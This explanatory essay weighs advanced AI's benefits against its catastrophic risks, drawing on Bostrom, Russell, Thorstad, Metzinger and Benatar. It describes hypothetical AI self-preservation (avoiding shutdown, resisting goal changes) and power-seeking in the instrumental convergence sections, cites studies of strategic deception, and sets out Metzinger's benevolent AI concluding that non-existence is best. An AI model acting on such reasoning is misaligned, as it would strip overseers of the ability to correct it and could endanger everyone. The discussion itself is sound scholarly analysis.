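# Advanced AI as a solver of humanity's problems and as a source of catastrophe

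## What is being weighed against what

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hope that it will cure diseases, lengthen lives, end poverty and speed up science. Many of them also warn that it could cause a catastrophe worse than any in history, including human extinction. Philosophers, economists and governments debate whether the power to solve humanity's problems brings with it the power to cause greater ones, whether an outcome that ends suffering by eliminating people could be acceptable, and how much risk the benefits justify.

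Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who models growth, suspects that AI's benefits and dangers go together. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he says that a world in which AI greatly speeds up innovation "may be the world where these existential risks are real". If so, nobody can have the benefits without the danger, and someone has to decide how much danger the benefits are worth. That decision would matter much less if safe systems could deliver most of the benefits. "Solving a problem" is also a loose description, which raises the question of whether removing people would count. A world without people contains no human disease or poverty, so anyone who judges outcomes only by the suffering left in them has to explain what would be wrong with it.

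### What the words mean

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The magazine Fortune (2025), covering a public call to halt work on superintelligence, used a higher bar, describing it as AI that could outperform all of humanity at most cognitive tasks, and noted that experts disagree on when, or whether, anyone will build it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines superintelligence more concretely, as AI that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It would do so in virtually every field, perhaps ten times faster. The paper reserves the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks.

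Neither the benefits nor the harms follow from the definition alone. Genewein and colleagues point out that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate. Counting "an end to disease" among the benefits is therefore an assumption. Claims of catastrophe also need their own supporting argument, because an AI system can excel at mathematics and still have little influence on the world. Its influence also depends on the tools, permissions and supervision that people give it.

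Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides it into three outcomes that public debate tends to conflate. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Irreversible collapse means that the survivors can never regain the capacity for a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people live on, possibly in comfort, with no meaningful influence over the future and no realistic way to get it back. Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for another. For example, showing that AI could wreck the world economy does not show that it could kill people in every scattered settlement on Earth.

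Losing control of AI is a related idea with a less settled meaning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Other definitions allow for recovery. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared several definitions and found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat the loss as necessarily irreversible. They propose a scale that runs from mild deviations, through great damage that is costly but still possible to contain, to a "strict" loss of control that is maximally severe and permanent, with extinction as the example. This top category combines extinction with permanent losses of control that could leave eight billion people alive, some of them perhaps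 living long and pleasant lives under arrangements they could no longer change. Any weighing of AI's harms needs to separate the two.

Advanced AI could cause catastrophe in several ways, and the two that matter most here are misalignment and misuse. A misaligned AI system pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a small case in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded the agent equally for reaching the coin and for reaching that spot, and it had learned to go to the spot. Misuse occurs when people use a working AI system to cause harm. Progress against misalignment does not automatically reduce misuse, because a system that does exactly what its user wants would also help a user who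 wants to poison people.

### The dangers of going without

Forgoing superintelligence would still leave people exposed to deadly risks. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), an Our World in Data page updated with United Nations figures, puts the number of deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or about 173,000 a day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rounds the daily figure to 170,000 and begins the case for building superintelligence fairly soon with it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that both building it and forgoing it are dangerous. Without it, people keep dying of disease and age, and other powerful technologies add an existential risk of their own. Building it brings unprecedented risks, but also a chance to reduce the existing ones.

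The daily death toll is an upper limit on the deaths that superintelligence could prevent in a day, not an estimate of how many it would prevent, and ordinary medicine may lower the toll in the meantime. These deaths also do not threaten the species. The same statistics show 132 million births in 2025, so the population grew by 69 million. That growth did not help the people who died, but for someone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a future, it makes the daily toll a different kind of loss from extinction.

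### Averages, and whose lives go into them

Most attempts to compare the two paths use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a person with 40 years left to live is offered a coin flip. Heads gives them 81 more years and tails kills them immediately. The expected value of flipping is 0.5 × 81 + 0.5 × 0 = 40.5 years, compared with 40 years for refusing, so a person who maximises expected years of life should flip.

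Bostrom expects most people to turn down a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them, and thinks they might still refuse with a bonus year added. Refusing need not be a mistake, because if someone values the next forty years more than the forty after them, doubling the years less than doubles their value. A calculation can allow for this by giving extra years less weight, which will favor more caution.

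The odds of an AI catastrophe are unknown, unlike those of a coin toss. There is no record of how often past superintelligences ended in disaster, so any probability used to weigh AI's benefits against its risks expresses somebody's degree of belief. Jones says that nobody can put a number on the chance that AI will bring a new age of prosperity or kill everyone. The calculation can still be useful because it shows how high the chance of disaster would have to be to change a decision.

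The comparison also depends on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only for how they affect people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. (Bostrom's version is narrower and includes only people alive now.) On an impersonal view, the value of possible future lives also counts, including lives that today's choices would bring about.

The gap between the two views is enormous. With a world population of 8.2 billion, a 1% chance that AI kills everyone means 82 million expected deaths among people now alive, about as many as the world already suffers in sixteen months. If a successful superintelligence would end all deaths at once, which is a very generous assumption, someone who counted only deaths among people now living could justify a delay of roughly sixteen months to remove that 1% risk, and not much more. (Counting lost years of life would change the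 figure, since extinction would also kill the young.) On an impersonal view, the 82 million are a small part of the loss, because extinction also prevents every later generation. Bostrom recalls work from 2003 showing that, in theory, even very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they lower existential risk. The 2026 paper adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later. A reader who rejects that choice has no reason to accept the paper's timetable, even if all its calculations are right.

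### Three senses of "acceptable"

Much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from the word "acceptable", which can describe an outcome, an action or a gamble. An outcome is acceptable if it would be good enough. An action is acceptable if somebody may permissibly take it to bring about an outcome. A gamble is acceptable if somebody may permissibly take it knowing that it could end badly.

These judgements can differ in ordinary life. If a surgeon killed one healthy patient and used the organs to save five others, more people would be alive, but most people would still call the killing wrong. A driver on the way to work accepts a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian. Most people think the drive is permissible, even though they think the death would be bad and causing it on purpose would be wrong.

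With AI, too, how good or bad an outcome would be is a separate question from whether anyone may cause it or risk it, and an argument about one does not settle the other. A person could believe that an empty, painless world would be better than the present one and still deny that anyone may create it. Another could regard extinction as the worst thing that could happen and still accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of it in exchange for cures.

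Even if launching superintelligence is a favourable gamble, perhaps nobody has the right to take it on other people's behalf. Bostrom calls a level of AI risk "acceptable" if launching at that level would raise the average expected remaining lifespan, adjusted for quality of life, of people alive today. This criterion doesn't consider whether those people consent. Bostrom likens the decision to risky heart surgery, but a heart patient agrees to the operation, while a developer of superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who hadn't agreed to it. Bostrom also grants that the old and the sick have more reason than the young and healthy to want an early launch. Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who design these systems may tolerate more risk than the average person.

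### What kinds of evidence there are

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians checked every step with several proof-checking programs. The proof followed a run of other AI results, including hundreds of solutions released in October. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede recount these results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, but question what such proofs add to human understanding. Genewein and colleagues also list an AI project that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs. This is a clear case of dual use, since defenders and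 attackers can both use knowledge of the flaws.

None of these systems is a superintelligence, and nobody has ever observed one. All evidence about what a superintelligence would do is therefore indirect.

Philosophical argument can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises and what else a moral view implies, but not whether a premise about future machines is true. Similarly, a modeller can change the assumptions in a formal model to see which ones most affect the recommended level of risk. Jones warns that the results of such models are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

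Experiments provide evidence about real systems, though usually in artificial settings. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of traits that could lead to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each study measured the trait it claimed to measure, covered the whole of that trait, and produced findings that would carry over to real use. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. No study scored high on the last of these criteria, and for the most dangerous traits perhaps none responsibly could, since a fully realistic test might itself be hazardous. The studies also covered only systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues conclude that the theoretical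 arguments for loss of control still stand, neither confirmed nor refuted.

The record of deployed AI is more realistic because it consists of what happened to actual users and victims. But it concerns systems weaker than the ones in dispute, and Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how common and severe AI-related harms are remains limited for most risks. Surveys can show what researchers and the public believe and how much danger they say they would tolerate, which matters for consent even if they are wrong about the danger. The decisions of companies and governments show which trade-offs people with power have made, often under pressure from competitors. Those decision-makers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed to harm.

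## The argument that power to solve problems is power to cause harm

A scientist who designs a vaccine has to know how a virus enters human cells and how the immune system fights it. Someone who wanted to make the virus deadlier would need much of the same knowledge. The philosophical case for expecting AI's benefits and dangers together generalises from examples like this one. It has four premises:

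1. Curing most diseases or preventing wars takes general skill in science, planning, persuasion and practical action, well beyond what people have now.
2. Such skill does not fix the ends it serves.
3. The more skill a system has, the worse the harm it could do in the service of bad ends.
4. Some highly skilled system will in fact serve bad ends, and nobody will stop it in time.

The first three premises imply that an AI system able to solve humanity's largest problems could also cause a catastrophe. The fourth premise is also needed to conclude that it probably would, because the ability to cause harm does not by itself make harm likely. For example, a surgeon knows more ways to kill a patient than a medical student does, but is still the safer person to perform an operation.

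The claim that an agent's skill doesn't determine its goals is conceptual, since anyone can test it by asking whether a brilliant agent with terrible goals makes sense. The other premises are empirical. Whether finding cures requires general skill depends on how much people can do with more limited tools. Whether the worst possible harm keeps growing depends on defences as well as on the attacker's abilities. Whether some system will cause a disaster depends on training methods, politics and luck.

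### Sixty years of the argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, saw both hope and danger in an "ultraintelligent machine", roughly what is now called a superintelligence. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) declares that human survival depends on building one early. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design even better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

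In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. All three promised better health or longer lives, but Joy warned that small advances, each sensible in itself, were adding up to great power and therefore great danger. He wanted researchers to give up work on self-replicating technologies. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

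Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), who had begun researching AI safety, applied the argument to AI in a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that people who picture intelligence as book learning underestimate the good AI could do as much as the harm, and may overlook AI as a remedy for other existential risks.

Yudkowsky also warned against a mistake the argument invites, which is to assume that an AI will do something because it can. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it won't unless it has some reason to. It is the same mistake to conclude that AI would wipe out humanity because it could, or that it would save millions of lives with new medicines because it could. Anyone who argues from capability to catastrophe also has to explain the motive, which could come from the people who use the system (misuse) or from the system's own goals (misalignment).

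### Do large gains and large risks come together?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) expresses the suspicion that AI's gains and dangers go together as a statistical correlation. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to transform medicine, that AI this powerful brings a 10% risk of extinction, and that weaker AI brings none. Today's estimate of the risk would be 5%. If AI then starts to cure one disease after another, the estimate should rise to 10%, because the cures are evidence that the dangerous kind of AI has arrived.

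Jones offers the correlation as a judgement, and the economic models in the same paper can't confirm it because they assume the level of risk. David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that humans, the only generally intelligent species, already show the pattern. The abstract reasoning that led to quantum physics also led to nuclear weapons, and the genetic engineering that may cure diseases may also produce catastrophic pathogens. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and went from farming to nuclear weapons in roughly the last 10,000. Horseshoe crabs, by contrast, have lasted more than 450 million years without endangering themselves.

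Klotz draws a stronger conclusion than most writers on AI risk. If the danger comes from general intelligence itself, from the capacity to change the world faster than one can predict the results, then even a well-aligned AI system would be dangerous.

The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on a single species, and that species has not gone extinct. Klotz grants that 300,000 years is too short to show whether general intelligence helps a species to last. The claim that every major capability carries a corresponding existential risk also looks too strong, since it is hard to say what extinction risk came with anaesthetics or clean drinking water. And the evolutionary record leaves out a possible benefit of intelligence, because humans might be clever enough to foresee an asteroid and deal with it. Klotz points out that intelligence did not help animals to survive past mass extinctions,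 but concedes that no species in those times was clever enough to do this.

### The misuse route

A catastrophe through misuse starts with people who want to do enormous harm but lack the means. They get access to a capable AI system, perhaps because it is public or they have stolen it or removed its safeguards. The system supplies knowledge they lack or does part of the work. They then have to obtain materials, make a weapon and use it before anyone stops them, and defences against it have to fail.

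Joy thought that knowledge was becoming the only real barrier to mass destruction. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to be large. Joy expected individuals or small groups to be able to misuse the newer technologies without large facilities or rare materials, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication increases the danger because a single engineered organism can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

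The phrase "knowledge alone" was an exaggeration, at least for biology. Someone with perfect instructions for making a pathogen still has to grow it, keep it alive and spread it. An AI system's advice could make each step easier without removing any of them, so the size of the danger depends on how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing what to do.

A government could also misuse AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first country or company with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. AI would speed up the leader's research into AI and then into weapons, cyberattacks and missile defence, until the leader could disarm its rivals without suffering much harm itself. In this scenario, the AI stays under its operators' control throughout, and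 the disaster for everyone outside the winning group would come from how the operators chose to use it.

Misuse leads more easily to some catastrophes than to others. A regime that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe because it would disempower humanity, though most people might survive it. A small group with an engineered disease might kill billions without causing extinction.

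### The misalignment route

Misalignment could cause catastrophe even if everyone who used AI meant well. The classic argument for this rests on two theses that Bostrom defined in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and developed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be very skilled at all three and use that skill only to count grains of sand or calculate the digits of pi.

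Bostrom gives several reasons why a truly intelligent machine might still pursue such a goal, even if the goal is pointless and killing people for its sake is wrong. Under David Hume's theory of motivation, a belief about what is good doesn't move anyone to act unless they also have a relevant desire. Even if Hume was wrong, an agent's other desires might be stronger. And if moral truths do motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning but lack the ability to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be very clever about acting on it, for example by moving his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

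The thesis has small exceptions. For instance, a mind that badly wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself would not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns only what is logically possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence goals that respect human beings. It does not imply that they would find it hard either, since the difficulty depends on how they train the system.

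Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals would lead an agent to the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists five of these intermediate goals. An agent has a reason to survive, because it can't work towards its final goal if it no longer exists. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because the present goal would then probably go unmet. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would help with almost any final goal. Even an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that there were 32.

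Bostrom qualifies all of these. An agent might alter its own goals so that others would trust it in a deal, or skip learning something because it has good advisers. It might leave resources alone because rivals already hold them. The pressure to acquire resources without limit is strongest for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand easily.

The danger follows from the two theses together. Suppose a superintelligence has a goal to which human welfare is irrelevant. People might try to switch it off or change its goal, and they live on land and use energy that it could put to other purposes. It might treat people well for as long as it needed their cooperation, but Bostrom warns that it would stop as soon as destroying humanity served its goal better.

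The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the whole biomedical literature and thought of millions of compounds to test. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. It uses the same scientific ability to look for the cure and to cause the disaster, both in pursuit of the goal its users gave it.

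### How strong is instrumental convergence?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the leading arguments for this danger don't succeed. Thorstad separates three claims. The first is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power. The third is that they would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An argument for existential catastrophe needs the third claim, which does not follow from the other two. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

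An AI system would have to be drastically misaligned to lack all such restraint. One that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned on many definitions but would threaten nobody. Thorstad accepts that training can produce odd goals. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. But Thorstad thinks these examples depend on very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

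That answer is good evidence against the idea that an AI would take requests literally because it can't tell what people mean. It is much weaker evidence about motives. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system could describe the right thing to do perfectly and have no inclination to do it. GPT-4o also had nothing to gain or lose in that conversation, and no means of giving anyone a tumour.

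Thorstad then turns to a mathematical defence of instrumental convergence that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their model contains an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

power(*s*) = ((1 − *d*) / *d*) × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward in *s* itself, and V(*s*) is the total reward the best plan can collect from *s* onwards. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is an average over the rewards the agent might turn out to have, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as *d* approaches 1. An agent therefore has a lot of power in a state if it can reach good rewards from there, wherever they turn out to lie.

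Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among states, and that moving towards more options tends to be the best choice. As a simplified example, suppose that a patient agent can settle permanently in one of four states, one of which is shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them, so in the other eighteen the agent does best to avoid it.

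One of Thorstad's three criticisms is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

Another criticism uses the same counting to reach the opposite result. It replaces shutdown with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three others, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 97% of the possible reward orderings, so most agents would go there. Perhaps engineers could then remove the danger by adding a Dreamland. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would notice that all those states are much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

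The last criticism seems the most important. We learn little about an agent that acquired its values through training by shuffling its rewards at random. Some shuffles of a person's values would favor robbing an old woman over helping her across the street, but upbringing makes those values unlikely. Thorstad thinks that even imperfect training could make such values unlikely in a superintelligence.

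Thorstad is more convincing about what the theorem fails to prove than about what training will achieve. Training gives developers evidence about how a system behaves in situations it has met, but a superintelligence might meet situations unlike any of them. The graded studies of deception and self-preservation in current models do not settle the matter either. Thorstad also requires the argument to establish a claim about "a wide range" of agents, but a single agent far ahead of all the others might be enough to cause a catastrophe. An agent without such a lead would have to overcome everyone else.

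### Defenders, laboratories and institutions

Defenders could also use AI to find flaws in their own software, detect outbreaks early and design vaccines, so the worst harm an attacker can achieve need not grow as everyone's abilities grow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects arguments for and against this hope in war. AI could help countries monitor arms-control agreements and avoid wars that begin with a misunderstanding. But it might also help an attacker invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that deter a nuclear attack.

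The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat the latter kind of attempt, even if a superintelligence assisted it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a government might fire first in a crisis because it feared such an attack, whether or not the attack could have worked.

The balance between attack and defence probably differs from one field to another. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers within hours of finding a flaw, though some owners will be slow to install it. Doctors can't vaccinate billions of people that quickly, even if AI designs the vaccine in an afternoon. The balance also depends on who gets the new ability first. Defenders against a misaligned superintelligence would have to rely on other AI systems, which might have the same faults if they were trained by the same methods.

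Another objection is that intelligence isn't the main constraint on change. A discovery changes the world only after people have tested it, manufactured it and fitted it into existing institutions, and these steps delay both benefits and harms. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who expect procurement and production to hold back AI's economic effects. Amadori and colleagues call a broader family of such views the "replacement doctrine". Its supporters think that AI will take over much human work and speed up science, but will not produce a weapon that defeats all rivals or cause human extinction. Many of them worry about unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass manipulation. These harms are serious, but societies would have some time to correct them.

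On balance, however, institutional delays probably slow the benefits more than they slow misuse, because many of them exist to protect people and someone who means harm can ignore them. A new medicine has to go through safety trials, but a poisoner needs nobody's approval and a cyberattack requires no factory. In Russell's story, the superintelligence gets its results quickly because it doesn't get its patients' consent. Physical limits affect both sides more equally, since cells take time to grow whoever is growing them. Institutions offer better protection against a misaligned system that needs factories, energy and human helpers, as long as people notice what it is doing while they can still refuse.

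### Could narrower AI deliver the benefits?

If the danger comes from combining general skill with the pursuit of goals, developers could try to build AI that lacks one or the other. They could confine a system to a single field, or give it knowledge but no goals to pursue in the world.

Narrow systems already do valuable work. Jones counts protein folding among the areas where AI has recently exceeded expectations. A program that predicts the shape of a protein can help people design drugs without needing to plan or persuade anybody. Each such success weakens the premise that great medical benefits require general skill. Even Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, would exempt AI from a ban if it works only on biology and was not trained on internet text.

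A narrow system can still be dual use. A model that designs proteins for medicine might also help someone design a toxin, and biology is one of the fields where misuse could be worst. Narrowness protects better against misalignment, since a system that knows only about proteins is poorly equipped to deceive its operators or take over their computers. But narrow systems can't provide some of the hoped-for benefits. It's hard to imagine a system that could prevent wars without knowing anything about politics, economics or how to change people's minds.

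The best-developed proposal for AI without goals is "Scientist AI", which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their own uncertainty to reduce the danger of overconfident predictions. Researchers could use the system to speed up science, including AI safety research. It could also serve as a guardrail on any AI agents that other developers build despite the danger. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) suggested that starting with AI that is not an agent might eventually lead to safe agents.

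If Scientist AI worked as intended, it would lack the motive that the misalignment route depends on, but its users would still have motives of their own. An accurate answer to a question about making a pathogen more contagious would help an attacker, so somebody would have to control who could ask it which questions.

Users could also restore the system's agency. Someone could ask it for the best next step towards a goal, carry out the step, report the result and ask again. If a simple program replaced the person, the combination would be an agent, even though the part that answers questions has no goals. Developers would have a commercial reason to do this, because an agent can work without waiting for people. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues themselves note that the leading companies increasingly focus on agents that can plan and act across almost every kind of task.

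The benefit lost by doing without AI agents depends on the problem. A laboratory trying to find out which protein a drug should target may need only a good answer from an AI. But running the trials, manufacturing the drug and getting it to patients in poor countries all take action, and people would still have to do most of that themselves.

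## Whether ending suffering by ending humanity could be acceptable

An AI agent told to "end all disease" could satisfy the instruction literally by eliminating everyone who can fall ill. Nobody who gives that instruction wants this, so the result would be a failure of design or communication. But a benevolent AI might understand exactly what people want, reason carefully about what would be good for them, and conclude that it would be best if nobody existed. Clearer instructions could prevent the misreading, but they would not change a conclusion the AI had reached on moral grounds.

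### How removing people can satisfy a goal

Suppose that engineers score a medical AI by how few people in the world are sick. The AI could improve its score by treating illness or by reducing the population. A world with no people would get the same perfect score as a world where everyone is healthy.

Counting healthy people instead would give a world with no people the lowest possible score. But the death of a sick patient would leave that count unchanged, and a world of healthy prisoners would score as well as a world of healthy free people. Each fix depends on somebody noticing what the measure leaves out. Russell's imagined request for a fast cancer cure, for example, left out the patients' consent.

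Even an AI that understood the request might kill the patients if its training had rewarded it for reducing the number of sick people. Hardly anyone would defend this, because people who want to end disease want to do so for the patients' sake. The moral question is harder when the AI has not made this kind of mistake.

### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, describes an AI of this kind. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, or that it is wrong to have children. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, expressly separates the scenario from cases in which human goals have unforeseen results once an AI carries them out. It has six premises:

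1. A superintelligence exists that far exceeds people in every field, including ethics, and they accept it as an authority on moral questions.
2. It is benevolent. It respects human interests and the values its makers gave it, among them the value of happiness in all sentient beings.
3. Sentient beings on Earth suffer far more than they realise, and almost never reach even a neutral balance of good and bad experience.
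4. Suffering is not the mirror image of happiness, because it has an urgency that happiness lacks. People sense this when they find it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier. Without realising it, they therefore hold the reduction of suffering as a higher value than the increase of happiness.
5. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. Evolution has given people an "existence bias", a drive to prolong their own existence at almost any cost, and this keeps them from seeing where the other premises lead.

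The superintelligence in Metzinger's essay concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet, and it decides to act benevolently. Metzinger does not specify what it does. Anti-natalists generally oppose having children and do not call for killing. Metzinger ends the essay by imagining an AI that tries to persuade people to end biological life peacefully.

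Metzinger intends the scenario to show that such an AI is conceivable and to make people think harder about their own moral intuitions. He says it is not a prediction and attaches no probability to it. The scenario serves its purpose well, but a conceivable conclusion can still be false, and several of the premises are doubtful.

Metzinger admits that the premise about the balance of suffering might be false, or that people might make it false. Meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain could make human lives clearly worth living, perhaps with the superintelligence's help, although wild animals would still suffer. The balance is also very hard to measure. Knutsson (2017), in *The World Destruction Argument*, quotes two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They nearly agreed about caged hens (−8 and −7), but one rated the lives of chickens raised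 for meat at 3 and the other at −8. If specialists differ that much about one kind of animal in familiar conditions, nobody can yet add up the balance for all sentient life.

Most people say they are glad to be alive. On Metzinger's premises, this testimony is biased by an evolved wish to live, and the superintelligence has to find better evidence. But evolution also gave people their aversion to pain. If an evolutionary origin discredits the wish to live, it isn't clear why it doesn't equally discredit the feeling that suffering is urgent. The bias also concerns people's own survival, whereas the conclusion concerns future beings, so someone could cling to life and still judge fairly whether to create another being.

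Metzinger doesn't think there are objective moral facts for the AI to discover. The AI only tries to make human intuitions consistent, and there may be more than one way to do that. Many people feel strongly that humanity should continue, and an AI that gave this intuition more weight could reach the opposite conclusion from the same data.

### Negative utilitarianism and the elimination argument

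Metzinger's AI ends up close to negative utilitarianism, the theory that one should minimise suffering and give no weight to adding happiness. In his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Toby Ord traces the idea to Karl Popper. According to Ord, Popper thought that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, and that there is no similar call to make a person who is doing well even happier.

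If someone could kill everyone painlessly, doing so would prevent all of the victims' future suffering, so negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right. According to the standard objection, it would surely be wrong, so the theory must be false. This is called an elimination argument, an objection to a moral theory on the ground that it would sometimes make killing everyone right. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the objection in 1955 against a view that Hedenius also held, that good things cannot make up for certain evils. R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958 and gave negative utilitarianism its name.

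The objection applies even to a paradise. If happiness has no weight and one inhabitant will some day prick a thumb on a rose thorn, preventing that small pain is reason enough to end the whole world painlessly.

Popper replied that Smart's conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were the test of right action. But Popper had proposed it only as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. A health minister, for example, can put pain relief first and still believe that other things matter.

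Milder versions of the theory do not automatically favour an empty world, because their implications depend on how much suffering the future holds and how severe it is. On what Ord calls the weak version, suffering counts for more than happiness, but enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. On the "lexical threshold" version, only suffering beyond some limit, such as prolonged torture, is too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh.

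Ord also applies the theory to medicine. Many negative utilitarians believe the average human life is bad on balance. If they are right, the best health system would typically be the one that saved the fewest lives. A negative utilitarian can reply that deaths cause grief and that a failing health service causes pain. Ord doubts these effects would outweigh the lifetime of suffering that each death supposedly prevents. Even if they did, the theory would still imply that murder greatly benefits its victim.

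### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion about extinction without relying on utilitarianism. Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, and that it would be better if humanity became extinct because no new people were born. The argument compares a person's existence with the same person never existing:

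| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar argues that even a very happy life harms the person who comes to live it. In his view, never existing has the advantage of avoiding pain, and the lost pleasure is not a disadvantage because nobody is there to miss it.

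In *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to critics, Benatar defends this asymmetry as the best explanation of several common judgements. Most philosophers who write on the subject think we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. We feel sad for people who suffer far away, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

None of this implies that anyone should die. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* explains that Benatar distinguishes between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. Someone can regret buying a dog and still think it wrong to have it put down. Benatar therefore accepts "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, but not "killing-extinction". *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) adds that Benatar would perhaps allow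 some further births, because the last generation's lives might otherwise be miserable.

Some critics reject the table. Thaddeus Metz finds it simpler to say that absent pain is merely not bad, just as absent pleasure is merely not good. In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen (2021) accepts the table for the sake of argument but argues that the conclusion does not follow from it.
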